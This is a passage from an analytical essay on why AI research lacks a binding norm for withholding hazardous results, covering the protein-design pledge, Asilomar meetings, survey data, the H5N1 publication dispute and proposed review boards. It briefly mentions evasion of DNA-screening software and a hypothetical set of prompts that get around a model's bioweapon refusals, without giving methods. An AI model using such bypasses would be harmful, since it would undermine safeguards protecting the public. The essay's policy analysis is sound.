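Protein designers, who use AI to invent proteins for medicines and other purposes, went further and made commitments. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety that led to a pledge. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed it when the university announced it, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. By April 2025, it had 186 signatories.

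The pledge, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), contains ten commitments. Four have a direct bearing on publication or its consequences:

- Signatories will evaluate their protein-design software and seek to reduce any meaningful risks. They can do this by testing it before release and limiting the release if a risk remains.
- They will communicate the benefits and risks of their research, for instance when they publish new software.
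- They will buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences.
- They will report concerning research practices, such as an intention to use protein design for harm.

The signatories keep openness as the default because they believe the benefits of sharing scientific methods strongly outweigh the risks. They warn against exaggerating a danger as an excuse for secrecy, and would restrict a system only if they had identified a meaningful risk they could not resolve. This publication norm is clearer than anything in the 2017 principles, although each signatory still decides which risks are meaningful.

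The pledge comes closer to meeting the conditions of 1975 than a general agreement on AI could. Many of the people who build these tools know each other, and a designed protein can do no physical harm until someone makes it. The companies that manufacture synthetic DNA can therefore act as a checkpoint. The pledge also suggests making DNA screening a condition of publication. A journal could enforce that fairly easily by asking where authors bought their DNA, without predicting how someone might misuse the research. However, the checkpoint depends on good screening software, and Microsoft's researchers found ways to evade the software companies were using.

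The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for failing to meet them, and signatories may carry them out "in ways that are appropriate for them". The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the signatories as leaders of research teams, so one signature can influence a whole laboratory. It does not bind rival laboratories and may not bind the signatory's employer. GeekWire reported that no Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories, although the company developed AlphaFold, the field's best-known software. Two of the company's researchers had signed as individuals by April 2025.

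In January 2025 another meeting produced recommendations for putting the commitments into practice. The report *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* addresses scientists as well as funding bodies and policy specialists, who could attach conditions to the work.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Participants in "The Spirit of Asilomar" meeting spent three months drafting and endorsing separate appeals, which they called entreaties. The organizers did not seek a single agreement. An entreaty needed the support of at least 10% of attendees, and 27 passed. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* puts the minimum at 30 named authors or supporters.

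This threshold preserved minority views, but an entreaty may represent the views of only a tenth of the participants. The 27 documents are not binding, but they cover subjects that the 1975 organizers excluded, and one condemns biological weapons.

Another entreaty, on AI and biotechnology, proposes "data access levels" that would place tighter restrictions on more dangerous AI models. Like the Partnership on AI's risk levels, they are modeled on biosafety levels. The entreaty accepts that levels would not be enough on their own and suggests further measures, such as checking users' credentials. According to the abstract of Bromberg's *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, many of the safeguards under discussion do not yet exist or lack adequate testing. In 1975, by contrast, scientists could adopt many of the recommended laboratory precautions immediately.

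The meeting covered a wider range of subjects than its predecessor but faced some of the same criticism. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that civil society groups, scientists and academics disputed the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals it might produce and argued that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves.

### A climate panel for AI at NeurIPS

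Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, has proposed that NeurIPS organize continuing work towards scientific consensus on questions that matter for AI policy. The work would be modeled on the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and would be a slower route to agreement than a single conference.

The IPCC publishes major assessments of climate science every few years. Governments and organizations nominate experts, and a central committee selects authors with a range of specialties and nationalities. The authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. If they cannot, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and can record dissent. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence.

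Bommasani suggests three inexpensive trials at NeurIPS:

- a standing group that works on points of disagreement throughout the year
- a special category of papers, such as surveys of expert opinion and analyses of conflicting evidence
- public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference

The trials could start with two technical questions: which tests of AI models are trustworthy, and what measurements should decide which models a law covers.

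One objection is that policy is not the business of a scientific conference. Bommasani replies that peer review already helps form scientific consensus, that NeurIPS accepts papers on policy, and that its scope has always expanded. The reply is convincing for technical questions, which Bommasani chose to focus on. It is less convincing for a rule on withholding research, because researchers would also have to decide how much openness to give up for safety, which evidence alone cannot settle.

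The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that opponents can still agree on better measurements or on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the evidence, found broad agreement that people should judge the openness of AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what is already possible. Experts still disagree about how large that risk is, but a shared test like this would help a reviewer decide whether publishing a model's weights would give attackers anything new.

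Bommasani acknowledges that the search for consensus can lead the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Bommasani also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has its own interests in policy, but thinks the conference could manage the resulting conflicts of interest as it already does in peer review.

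The results would not bind anyone. Governments help prepare and endorse the IPCC's summaries, which gives them influence in climate negotiations, but NeurIPS has no such relationship with governments. It could apply a consensus to its own papers, though the proposal does not include this. A survey of researchers on when to withhold a result would be an inexpensive first step towards a publication norm, and would show whether researchers agree enough to justify writing one.

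### The Asilomar principles of 2026

On April 8 and 9, 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI and the risks of nuclear and biological weapons. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), published in June, presents seven principles that the conference's secretariat adopted after the meeting. One is that AI must never initiate or authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

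Under the fourth principle, the most relevant to publication, developers of the most advanced AI should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether they make weapons easier to obtain or use, and support stronger oversight as risks increase. The principle does not specify what result should delay a release. The fifth includes a warning against disclosing sensitive nuclear or biological information that could help malicious actors, but this warning concerns AI systems that monitor nuclear and biological activities, such as those used to detect secret weapons programs, and is not a general rule for research papers.

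The experts' discussions informed the 2026 principles, but only the secretariat adopted them, so companies whose employees attended made no commitment by doing so. At Asilomar in 1975, the participants debated and voted on the statement. The 2026 principles also have less visible support than *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 AI company employees about the speed of AI development rather than publication. Berke and colleagues describe their principles as the first statement of a continuing "Asilomar Process", so later versions could add signatories and more specific duties.

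## Why no binding norm covers the field

Eight years after the Malicious Use report, AI researchers have plenty of advice, company policies and conference rules on publication, but no binding norm covers the whole field. There are six main explanations: researchers gain by publishing first, well-meaning groups misjudge risks, nobody controls every outlet, experts disagree about what is dangerous, outsiders suspect companies of using safety as an excuse, and countries compete. All six could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For instance, giving researchers credit for work they hold back would not stop someone from publishing a dangerous result they believe is safe.

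### The reward for publishing first

A simple game illustrates the incentive problem. Two laboratories have found the same hazardous result, and each must decide whether to publish it. The numbers are illustrative. A higher number means a better outcome for the laboratory, counting everything it cares about, including credit and public safety.

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
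| **A publishes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by also holding back but 4 by publishing alone and taking all the credit. If A expects B to publish, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 by publishing too. Whatever B does, A does better by publishing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore publish and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each still gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than one point for publishing would make holding back the better choice, and a binding norm would supply such a penalty.

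Protecting priority is a gentler remedy. If the field gave both laboratories credit for the discovery, publishing alone would be worth only 2. If B holds back, A then gets 3 by waiting and 2 by publishing, so A should wait. If B publishes, A should still publish. Both holding back and both publishing are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so.

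Trust is harder to sustain among many laboratories. Suppose ten laboratories decide independently whether to publish, and a single publication makes everyone else's restraint pointless. A laboratory then benefits from holding back only if the other nine are more likely than not to all hold back too, so each of them would need about a 93% chance of doing so.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers who expect someone else to publish anyway should ask what they would want the whole field to do. In the game, this means comparing the payoff of 3 when both laboratories hold back with the payoff of 1 when both publish, which favors holding back. But a laboratory that holds back on this reasoning gets nothing if its rival publishes.

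The game describes academics fairly well. One reason they give for posting preprints is fear that a rival will publish first. Security researchers are under similar pressure, yet many wait for a manufacturer to repair a flaw before they publish it. Coordinated disclosure only delays their work, and they still publish it under their own names. This suggests that researchers will accept restraint if they can keep the credit.

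The game describes companies less well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025, and asked what companies would do with models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use, four expected a public release, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that it would vary by company. The figure in the paper's abstract is higher, with 17 of 25 expecting companies to increasingly reserve such models for themselves or governments.

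Competition was the most common reason for expecting secrecy. In 12 interviews, participants said that releasing such a model could help a company's rivals. But in 10 interviews, they mentioned financial pressure to release it, because companies need revenue and investors. Competition can therefore push a company toward either secrecy or release, whereas in the game it always rewards publication.

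### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can also fail when nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several groups that care only about the common good, any of which can take some action alone, such as publishing a result. Each group estimates the value of the action with some random error. If the action is harmful, most groups will see this, but the most optimistic one may go ahead. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

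Suppose ten groups have a hazardous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, even though none of the groups is reckless. With two groups it would be 19%, and with thirty it would be 96%.

This calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to be wrong together. If they always agreed, the risk would be 10%, the same as for one group. AI researchers read many of the same papers and watch each other's releases, so the true figure for ten such groups is probably between 10% and 65%.

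Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive* magazine believed this secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. They knew this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought the benefits were greater. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether they were wrong. The Brown students who released their replica of GPT-2 also believed they were acting in the public interest.

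Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. Groups can share their information and reasoning, as Connor Leahy did before deciding not to release a replica of GPT-2. If they cannot communicate, each can require stronger evidence before acting, and the more groups there are, the stronger that evidence should be. They can also defer to a collective decision, such as a majority vote. In the example of ten groups, at least six would have to make the same mistake for a majority to approve the hazardous result. If their errors were independent, this would happen about once in 7,000 cases.

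A collective rule that required unanimous approval would create the opposite problem. Suppose all ten groups must approve a publication, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful result dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Without any rule, a useful result would almost certainly come out, because a single willing group could publish it.

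In theory, a majority vote avoids both errors, but someone has to decide who votes. If only groups able to publish a result can vote, the people it might harm have no say. Such a vote also excludes researchers who stopped working on the subject because they thought it too dangerous, which could bias the outcome towards publication.

### No gatekeeper with both power and trust

A collective decision also needs someone to enforce it. The Partnership on AI found it difficult to recommend one editorial policy for all AI outlets because they varied so much. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute argued that AI research, development and funding were fragmented, and that publication norms were therefore fragmented too and in many cases contradictory. An author whose paper fails one conference's ethics review can submit it to another conference, usually without changing the criticized methods.

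In the early 2000s, some people feared that two published biology studies could help someone make biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen for papers especially prone to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have reduced the unilateralist's curse. A similar agreement among AI journals would cover much less of the field, because AI researchers publish mainly through conferences and preprints.

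It is also unclear whom AI researchers would accept as a gatekeeper. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, asking how much they would trust various organizations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and a hypothetical intergovernmental research organization both scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98, the Partnership on AI 1.89 and the United Nations 1.74. National governments and militaries scored relatively low, and researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73.

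States, which can enforce a law, were among the less trusted bodies, while scientific associations were trusted but had little power. This may help explain why researchers have not created a gatekeeper themselves. It explains the lack of a law less well, since a government can pass one without their approval.

Researchers can sometimes impose a sanction without a gatekeeper. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which applied image analysis to military operations, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Of the respondents Zhang and colleagues asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on them. Such pressure depends on many people objecting strongly to the same thing, and researchers have no comparable agreement about hazardous publications.

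### Disagreement about what is hazardous

In its consultations, the Partnership on AI found that some researchers thought the effects of their work on society were outside their job. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Many more agreed that good outcomes were important but disagreed strongly about how to achieve them.

Even if researchers agreed about the danger, they could still disagree about whether to publish. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a similar model, he acknowledged the dangers but argued that they made openness more important, because researchers needed the tools to develop defenses.

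Shevlane and Dafoe break such disputes down into more specific questions. They ask whether attackers could get the knowledge without the publication, whether attackers could use it, whether it would help defenders find a solution, and whether defenders could put that solution into practice. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Publishing a method for imitating voices might help others build a detector, but using the detector might require monitoring private calls, would take a lot of computing power and could flag genuine callers. Experts might therefore disagree about whether the detector is a strong defense or no defense at all.

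Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of AI cases, publishing research would do more to promote misuse than to prevent it. They did not weigh the other benefits of openness, such as faster scientific progress, so their conclusion does not mean researchers should have withheld the work in all those cases.

Fields also differ in what they consider responsible to publish. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called this irresponsible. Security researchers are used to publishing flaws that a software update can fix, but the only complete remedy here was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. AI research affects software, biology and everyday communication, so people from these areas may bring incompatible ideas of responsible publication.

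AI researchers think some parts of a project should be shared more openly than others. Zhang and colleagues asked how openly researchers should share each part, on a scale where 5 means "it must be shared every time" and 3 means that researchers are encouraged to share it.

| Part of the research | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
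| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

For the high-level description of methods, 84% of respondents chose the strictest sharing requirement, compared with 22% for the trained model. A norm against releasing certain model weights would therefore probably meet less resistance than one against describing certain methods, but it would not contain a hazard that lies in the method itself.

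The Partnership on AI points out that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. But a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere, so an inconsistent decision usually does limited damage. A binding norm would remove that option, so researchers could reasonably demand a clearer definition of a hazardous result before accepting the norm.

### Safety as a cover for commercial secrecy

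Critics fault technology companies for not always publishing their data or code, and the Partnership on AI found it hard to tell real caution from the protection of valuable technology.

The interviews by Field and colleagues give the critics some support. Participants mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for keeping models internal in 12 interviews, and security in only six. There were also ten mentions of limited computing power, which a company might prefer to use for its own research instead of serving customers.

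The categories overlap, however. Field and colleagues counted fear of distillation under security. Distillation means training a model to imitate a better one from its outputs. It could give dangerous abilities to someone careless or a cheap copy to a competitor. A company that withholds a model to prevent distillation may be sincere about the danger and still profit from the secrecy.

Only 25 of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited took part. They were also predicting what companies would do with future models, so their answers are not evidence that companies already publish fewer papers. But if they are right, companies will become more secretive for business reasons, with or without a norm about safety. One participant saw a big risk in keeping models entirely internal, because outsiders would have less information.

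Suspicion of companies was not universal, at least in 2019, when researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than Facebook. Suspicion is also mainly a reason not to let a company judge its own case. An outside institution of the kind Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted could reject a weak excuse if it had access to the company's evidence, so suspicion could even be an argument for a binding norm. Persuading companies to show such a body their unpublished work would be harder.

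### National rivalry

Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws can shift the unilateralist's curse from individual researchers to countries. If researchers obey their own country's law, the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. If nine countries forbade publishing a method but a tenth permitted it, people everywhere could still read the paper online.

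Rivalry between governments explains the lack of an international norm better than the lack of national ones. A government may fear that restraint will let a rival get ahead, but rivals can also read what is published, so competition can equally lead a government to impose secrecy. The governments that knew how the hydrogen bomb worked kept it secret despite their rivalry, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted nuclear information within one country.

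Researchers seemed less worried than the American public about competition between the United States and China. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Reducing the risks of US-China competition scored 1.77, the lowest of the 13, while most issues scored around 2.5. The American public gave it 2.52 in an earlier survey. Researchers who had studied in China as undergraduates gave it 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those who had studied in the United States and 1.59 for those who had studied in Europe.

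The wording may have lowered these scores, because a respondent could consider the rivalry dangerous but doubt that companies and governments could manage it. The survey also dates from 2019 and covers researchers, who do not negotiate treaties.

Its results on trust are more discouraging for an international agreement. Respondents trusted Chinese technology companies less than every American company listed except Facebook. Respondents who had studied in the United States trusted Chinese companies, and China's government and military, less than those who had studied in China did. In the game with protected priority, each side holds back from publishing only if it trusts the other, so distrust between countries could keep both publishing even if an agreement would benefit them.

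### What researchers think of review before publication

A survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that most researchers do not oppose all restraint, so the lack of a binding norm needs another explanation. They conducted it in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. Respondents considered whether research institutions should practice "pre-publication review" of work that might cause harm, taking its cost into account. Of those who answered, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat), 33% disagreed (14% strongly), and 6% did not know.

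Zhang and colleagues defined the review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to affect the decision, for instance by leading the team to leave something out. Each institution would run its own review. The question did not mention an outside body or a penalty, so the 59% who supported review had not endorsed a binding norm for the field.

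Only 17% of the 3,030 researchers the team contacted answered the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their published work was less influential on average. People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support review. If they were also more likely to answer the survey, support in the whole field may have been lower than the survey found.

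*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In the survey, 59% said it is unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse. This was the only question on dual use, according to *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual-use research in the same field. Michael and colleagues caution that some answers may partly reflect how respondents wanted to position themselves in a debate. People in the United States were overrepresented, and senior researchers and academics probably were too.

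The 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues suggest a similar limit to support for restraint. Almost all participants favored measures to make AI development more transparent, but they were split on regulatory "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. The interviews were about automating AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about publication.

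The answers to these three sets of questions do not show how many researchers would let an outside body stop a publication, but they suggest that hostility to all restraint is not the main obstacle. A conference or legislature could act with 59% support, whereas a voluntary norm needs cooperation from almost everyone who could publish a given result, and a third of respondents opposed even an hour's discussion.

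### The case against a binding norm

Some people think the field is better off without such a norm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, argues that a general duty to conform would slow progress almost everywhere. Its author points out that people with unpopular ideas already risk losing funding, promotion and their peers' approval. The post cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands, as one example of someone who benefited the world by acting alone.

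Bostrom and colleagues concede that important progress has often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. But they argue that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that scientists are under less pressure to conform than they once were, since science now rewards originality and being first.

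The forum post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but its author thinks people understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor problem. The magazine that published the hydrogen bomb's mechanism is a counterexample, because its staff knew the danger and published for what they considered good reasons. One case cannot show how common such people are, but a single publication may be enough to cause harm.

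Another objection is that a binding norm would be premature. The Partnership on AI noted that rapid progress had given AI researchers less time than researchers in biosecurity and cybersecurity to develop norms for risky work. It wanted the field to try out practices and revise them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against fitting norms too closely to current technology. A law written around models of GPT-2's size in February 2019 would have been out of date by November, when other developers had released larger ones. However, a rule can include a review date, and the US loosened its rules on recombinant DNA as scientists gained experience.

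A badly designed norm could also make researchers resentful and more skeptical of better proposals later. The Partnership on AI feared this resentment, which would be more likely if reviews were too slow for the pace of AI research or if decisions seemed arbitrary or ideological.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews worried most often about the concentration of power and about AI progress speeding up in secret. A norm that restricted publication but not development could make both worse. A company would keep using its hazardous finding internally, while university researchers could no longer examine it or develop defenses. To avoid this, the norm would have to give some independent experts access to withheld findings.

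Finally, restricting publication is only one way to prevent misuse. Companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders, and Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put more effort into beneficial projects and into reducing harmful uses. If such measures worked well enough, the lack of a binding publication norm would not be a failure. But they work better for some dangers than others, because a designed toxin has to be physically made before it can do harm and a hacking tool does not.

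These arguments are strong against a norm that would cover most AI research, but much weaker against one limited to results that could help someone cause mass casualties. Such a norm would affect few papers, and the possible harm is large enough to justify some loss of openness. Its supporters would still have to define those results clearly enough for researchers to recognize them before posting.

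## Proposed advisory boards and clearinghouses

A field can appoint experts to judge difficult cases as they come up, instead of defining every hazardous result in advance. A review body is a group outside the researchers' organization that advises on or decides how to publish hazardous findings. A clearinghouse also holds the sensitive material and decides, or arranges, who may see it. The best-known review body is the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the Partnership on AI suggested as a possible model for AI. In its most famous case, the board advised two journals to leave out dangerous details. It then reversed its advice, partly because no clearinghouse existed to pass those details to the people who needed them.

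### The biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in early 2004, on the recommendation of a National Academies report, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014). The board advises the government on dual-use research in biology. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting members, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing. Fifteen federal agencies and departments take part without a vote.

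In late 2011 the board reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among humans. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The board had no legal power to stop either journal from publishing or to require changes, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

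In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full and advised the journals to remove the information someone would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts the chair's explanation that the advice was not meant to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them.

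Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues then announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for debate. In February 2012, at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to consider revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

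*One Study, Two Paths*, an article written shortly afterwards, gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and it "couldn't make redaction work", as board member Ken Berns put it. No good international system existed for sending the redacted details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to set one up.

Nobody had clear authority to choose the recipients either. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that an American agency could not easily decide for everyone, because one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands and the journals were international. US policy also made redaction harder. A 1985 presidential directive let researchers publish basic research freely unless the government classified it, with no intermediate option. Classification was impractical because the teams had already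 done the work in unclassified laboratories. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, the government could have required redaction only by invoking its export controls.

The Partnership on AI concluded from the reversal that nobody knows whether the journals would have followed the original advice. Neither journal published the full paper while that advice stood, so a board without legal power can evidently delay publication. But the advice lasted only about three months, and the board's influence would have been fully tested only if it had insisted on redaction and the authors had refused.

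The board also had the advantage of seeing both papers before they were published. An AI team would often have posted a preprint before any editor thought to ask for advice.

The US government later introduced special reviews of risky experiments before funding them. These reviews gave expert judgments more force, but only over government-funded research. Epstein notes that the government would need new regulations or a new law to cover privately funded work, which in AI includes most research at the leading companies.

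### How rarely journals flag or reject a paper

Journal editors had been trying to handle such papers themselves since 2003, when 32 of them, mostly based in the United States, issued a joint statement. Bostrom and colleagues thought this agreement might have reduced the unilateralist's curse. The editors said that papers must contain enough detail for others to check the results, and that journals should set up ways to review security risks. *Dual dual-use research of concern* adds that, under the statement, an editor could ask for changes or refuse a paper if the potential harm outweighed the benefit to society. According to The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, Ron Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology, said, "It can't be done by one country alone," and urged all journals to adopt the guidelines.

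Rappert collected figures on what happened next:

- The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent only three of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review, or about one in 5,300.
- The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions from 2005 to 2008 as potentially dual-use, or about one in 2,600. It rejected none of them for this reason.
- The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014. It turned down both because of their scientific quality.
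- Denmark's biosecurity agency, which licenses projects with direct weapons potential, had not identified a single publication of concern by January 2014.

Dangerous papers may be rare. The head of the US institute that funded much of the country's biodefense research reportedly said the National Institutes of Health had never concluded, in hindsight, that it should not have funded or published a project, though this is the agency's judgment of its own record. Rappert found the low counts remarkable because US biodefense funding had grown by billions of dollars after 2001, much of it for work likely to raise concern. He attributed the counts partly to how people identify and describe security risks and weigh them against benefits. The official frameworks did not specify how to weigh them, and several scientific bodies had warned that researchers were largely unaware of how others could misuse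 their work.

Many journals also had no system for finding papers on dual-use research. *One Study, Two Paths* cites a survey of 155 journals in which 7.7% had a written policy on such research and 5.8% had reviewed a case. Editors were still comparing methods in September 2025, when the World Health Organization held a meeting with publishers that it describes in *Governance of dual-use research*.

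Papers are usually published even when someone raises security concerns about them. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the best-known disputes, including those over the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and the synthesis of horsepox. In each case, the editors and review bodies involved eventually favored publication. Editors often asked authors for more information about their safety precautions and printed an editorial on the value of the work. Journals rarely reject a paper on security grounds, according to *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation*.

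These figures allow a rough estimate of an AI board's workload. If NeurIPS referred papers as rarely as the biology journals did, its 21,575 submissions in 2025 would have produced four to eight cases. At the rate at which NeurIPS reviewers flagged papers over inappropriate applications and impact in 2023, they would have produced about 130. A small group of experts could study eight papers closely, but 130 would require a much larger organization, so a board would have to set its threshold for referral before recruiting anyone.

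### Four proposals for AI

The Partnership on AI suggested an advisory body in 2021, and Hagendorff had earlier proposed a state agency. In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a review board for foundation models. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contains the most detailed plan, which includes a committee to decide when researchers may withhold material.

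| Proposed body | Who submits | Who decides | Appeal | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | Not specified | Not specified | None described | Advice |
| State AI agency | Not specified | The agency | None described | Could have legal powers |
| Foundation models review board | Researchers who want access to a model | The developer, after the board's recommendation | The developer's decision is final | Advice to the developer |
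| Committee on withholding | Researchers who want to withhold material | The lead researcher and outside reviewers | A second committee | None until a journal, funder or laboratory adopts it |

The Partnership on AI asked the field only to explore the idea of an advisory body similar to the biosecurity board, which writes general guidance and advises on particular papers. The US government set up that board after the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Partnership hoped AI researchers would not wait for a comparable disaster. The Partnership set no criteria for the advisory body, though its list of factors for sorting research into risk levels could be a starting point.

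The Partnership also proposed a database of AI researchers, ethicists and specialists from other fields. A conference could use it to find a reviewer for a paper on voice imitation, for example, and a research team could use it to get advice before starting work. The advice would not be binding, so a team could ignore it. But a database would be much easier to set up than a board, and it would give conferences access to expertise that their technical reviewers often lack.

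**The state AI agency** would have the most power of the proposed bodies. Hagendorff compared it to the authorities that protect the public from environmental and nuclear hazards. It would monitor new technology, keep some sensitive information classified, and tell the public that such information exists and what could happen if it spread. It could use Hagendorff's five factors as criteria, including the size of the possible harm and the skill an attacker would need. Until such an agency existed, research teams, their institutions, journal editors and independent committees would share the work.

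An agency with legal powers could create a binding norm within one country, but it would first have to find out about hazardous results. Hagendorff acknowledged that compulsory registration or reporting could drive some research into secrecy. Researchers who expect the agency to classify their work have a reason not to report it, particularly since AI researchers tend to have little trust in national governments.

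**The foundation models review board** proposed by Liang and colleagues would deal with models that a company has already decided not to release fully. The developer would announce which models outside researchers could apply to study. Applicants would explain their research, what access it required and how to manage the risks. The board would then assess each application and make a recommendation to the developer.

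A board shared by several companies could provide the common vetting that OpenAI found it needed during the release of GPT-2. However, each company would choose which models to offer and could refuse an applicant whom the board supported. A company that wanted to avoid criticism could therefore deny its critics access, although a public recommendation from the board would make this more embarrassing.

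### A committee that approves secrecy

Navaie's committee is part of a proposed code for AI safety research. The code would require researchers to share their data, code and models unless they can justify withholding them. Researchers would therefore need approval to keep something secret, whereas the other review bodies would mostly consider whether something is too dangerous to release.

Suppose a team claims that its training method stops a model from helping people make biological weapons. The team has also found some prompts that still get around the method, and it wants to publish the claim but withhold the prompts. The procedure would work as follows:

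1. The team's lead researcher forms a committee with a safety reviewer who has no connection to the study and at least one outside expert, in this case perhaps a biologist.
2. The committee fills in a form with five parts: who could misuse the prompts and how; how likely and serious the harm is; whether redaction or limited sharing would reduce it; how much to disclose; and when to reconsider. A missing part is a reason to refuse permission to withhold.
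3. The committee chooses one of four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, or delayed release.
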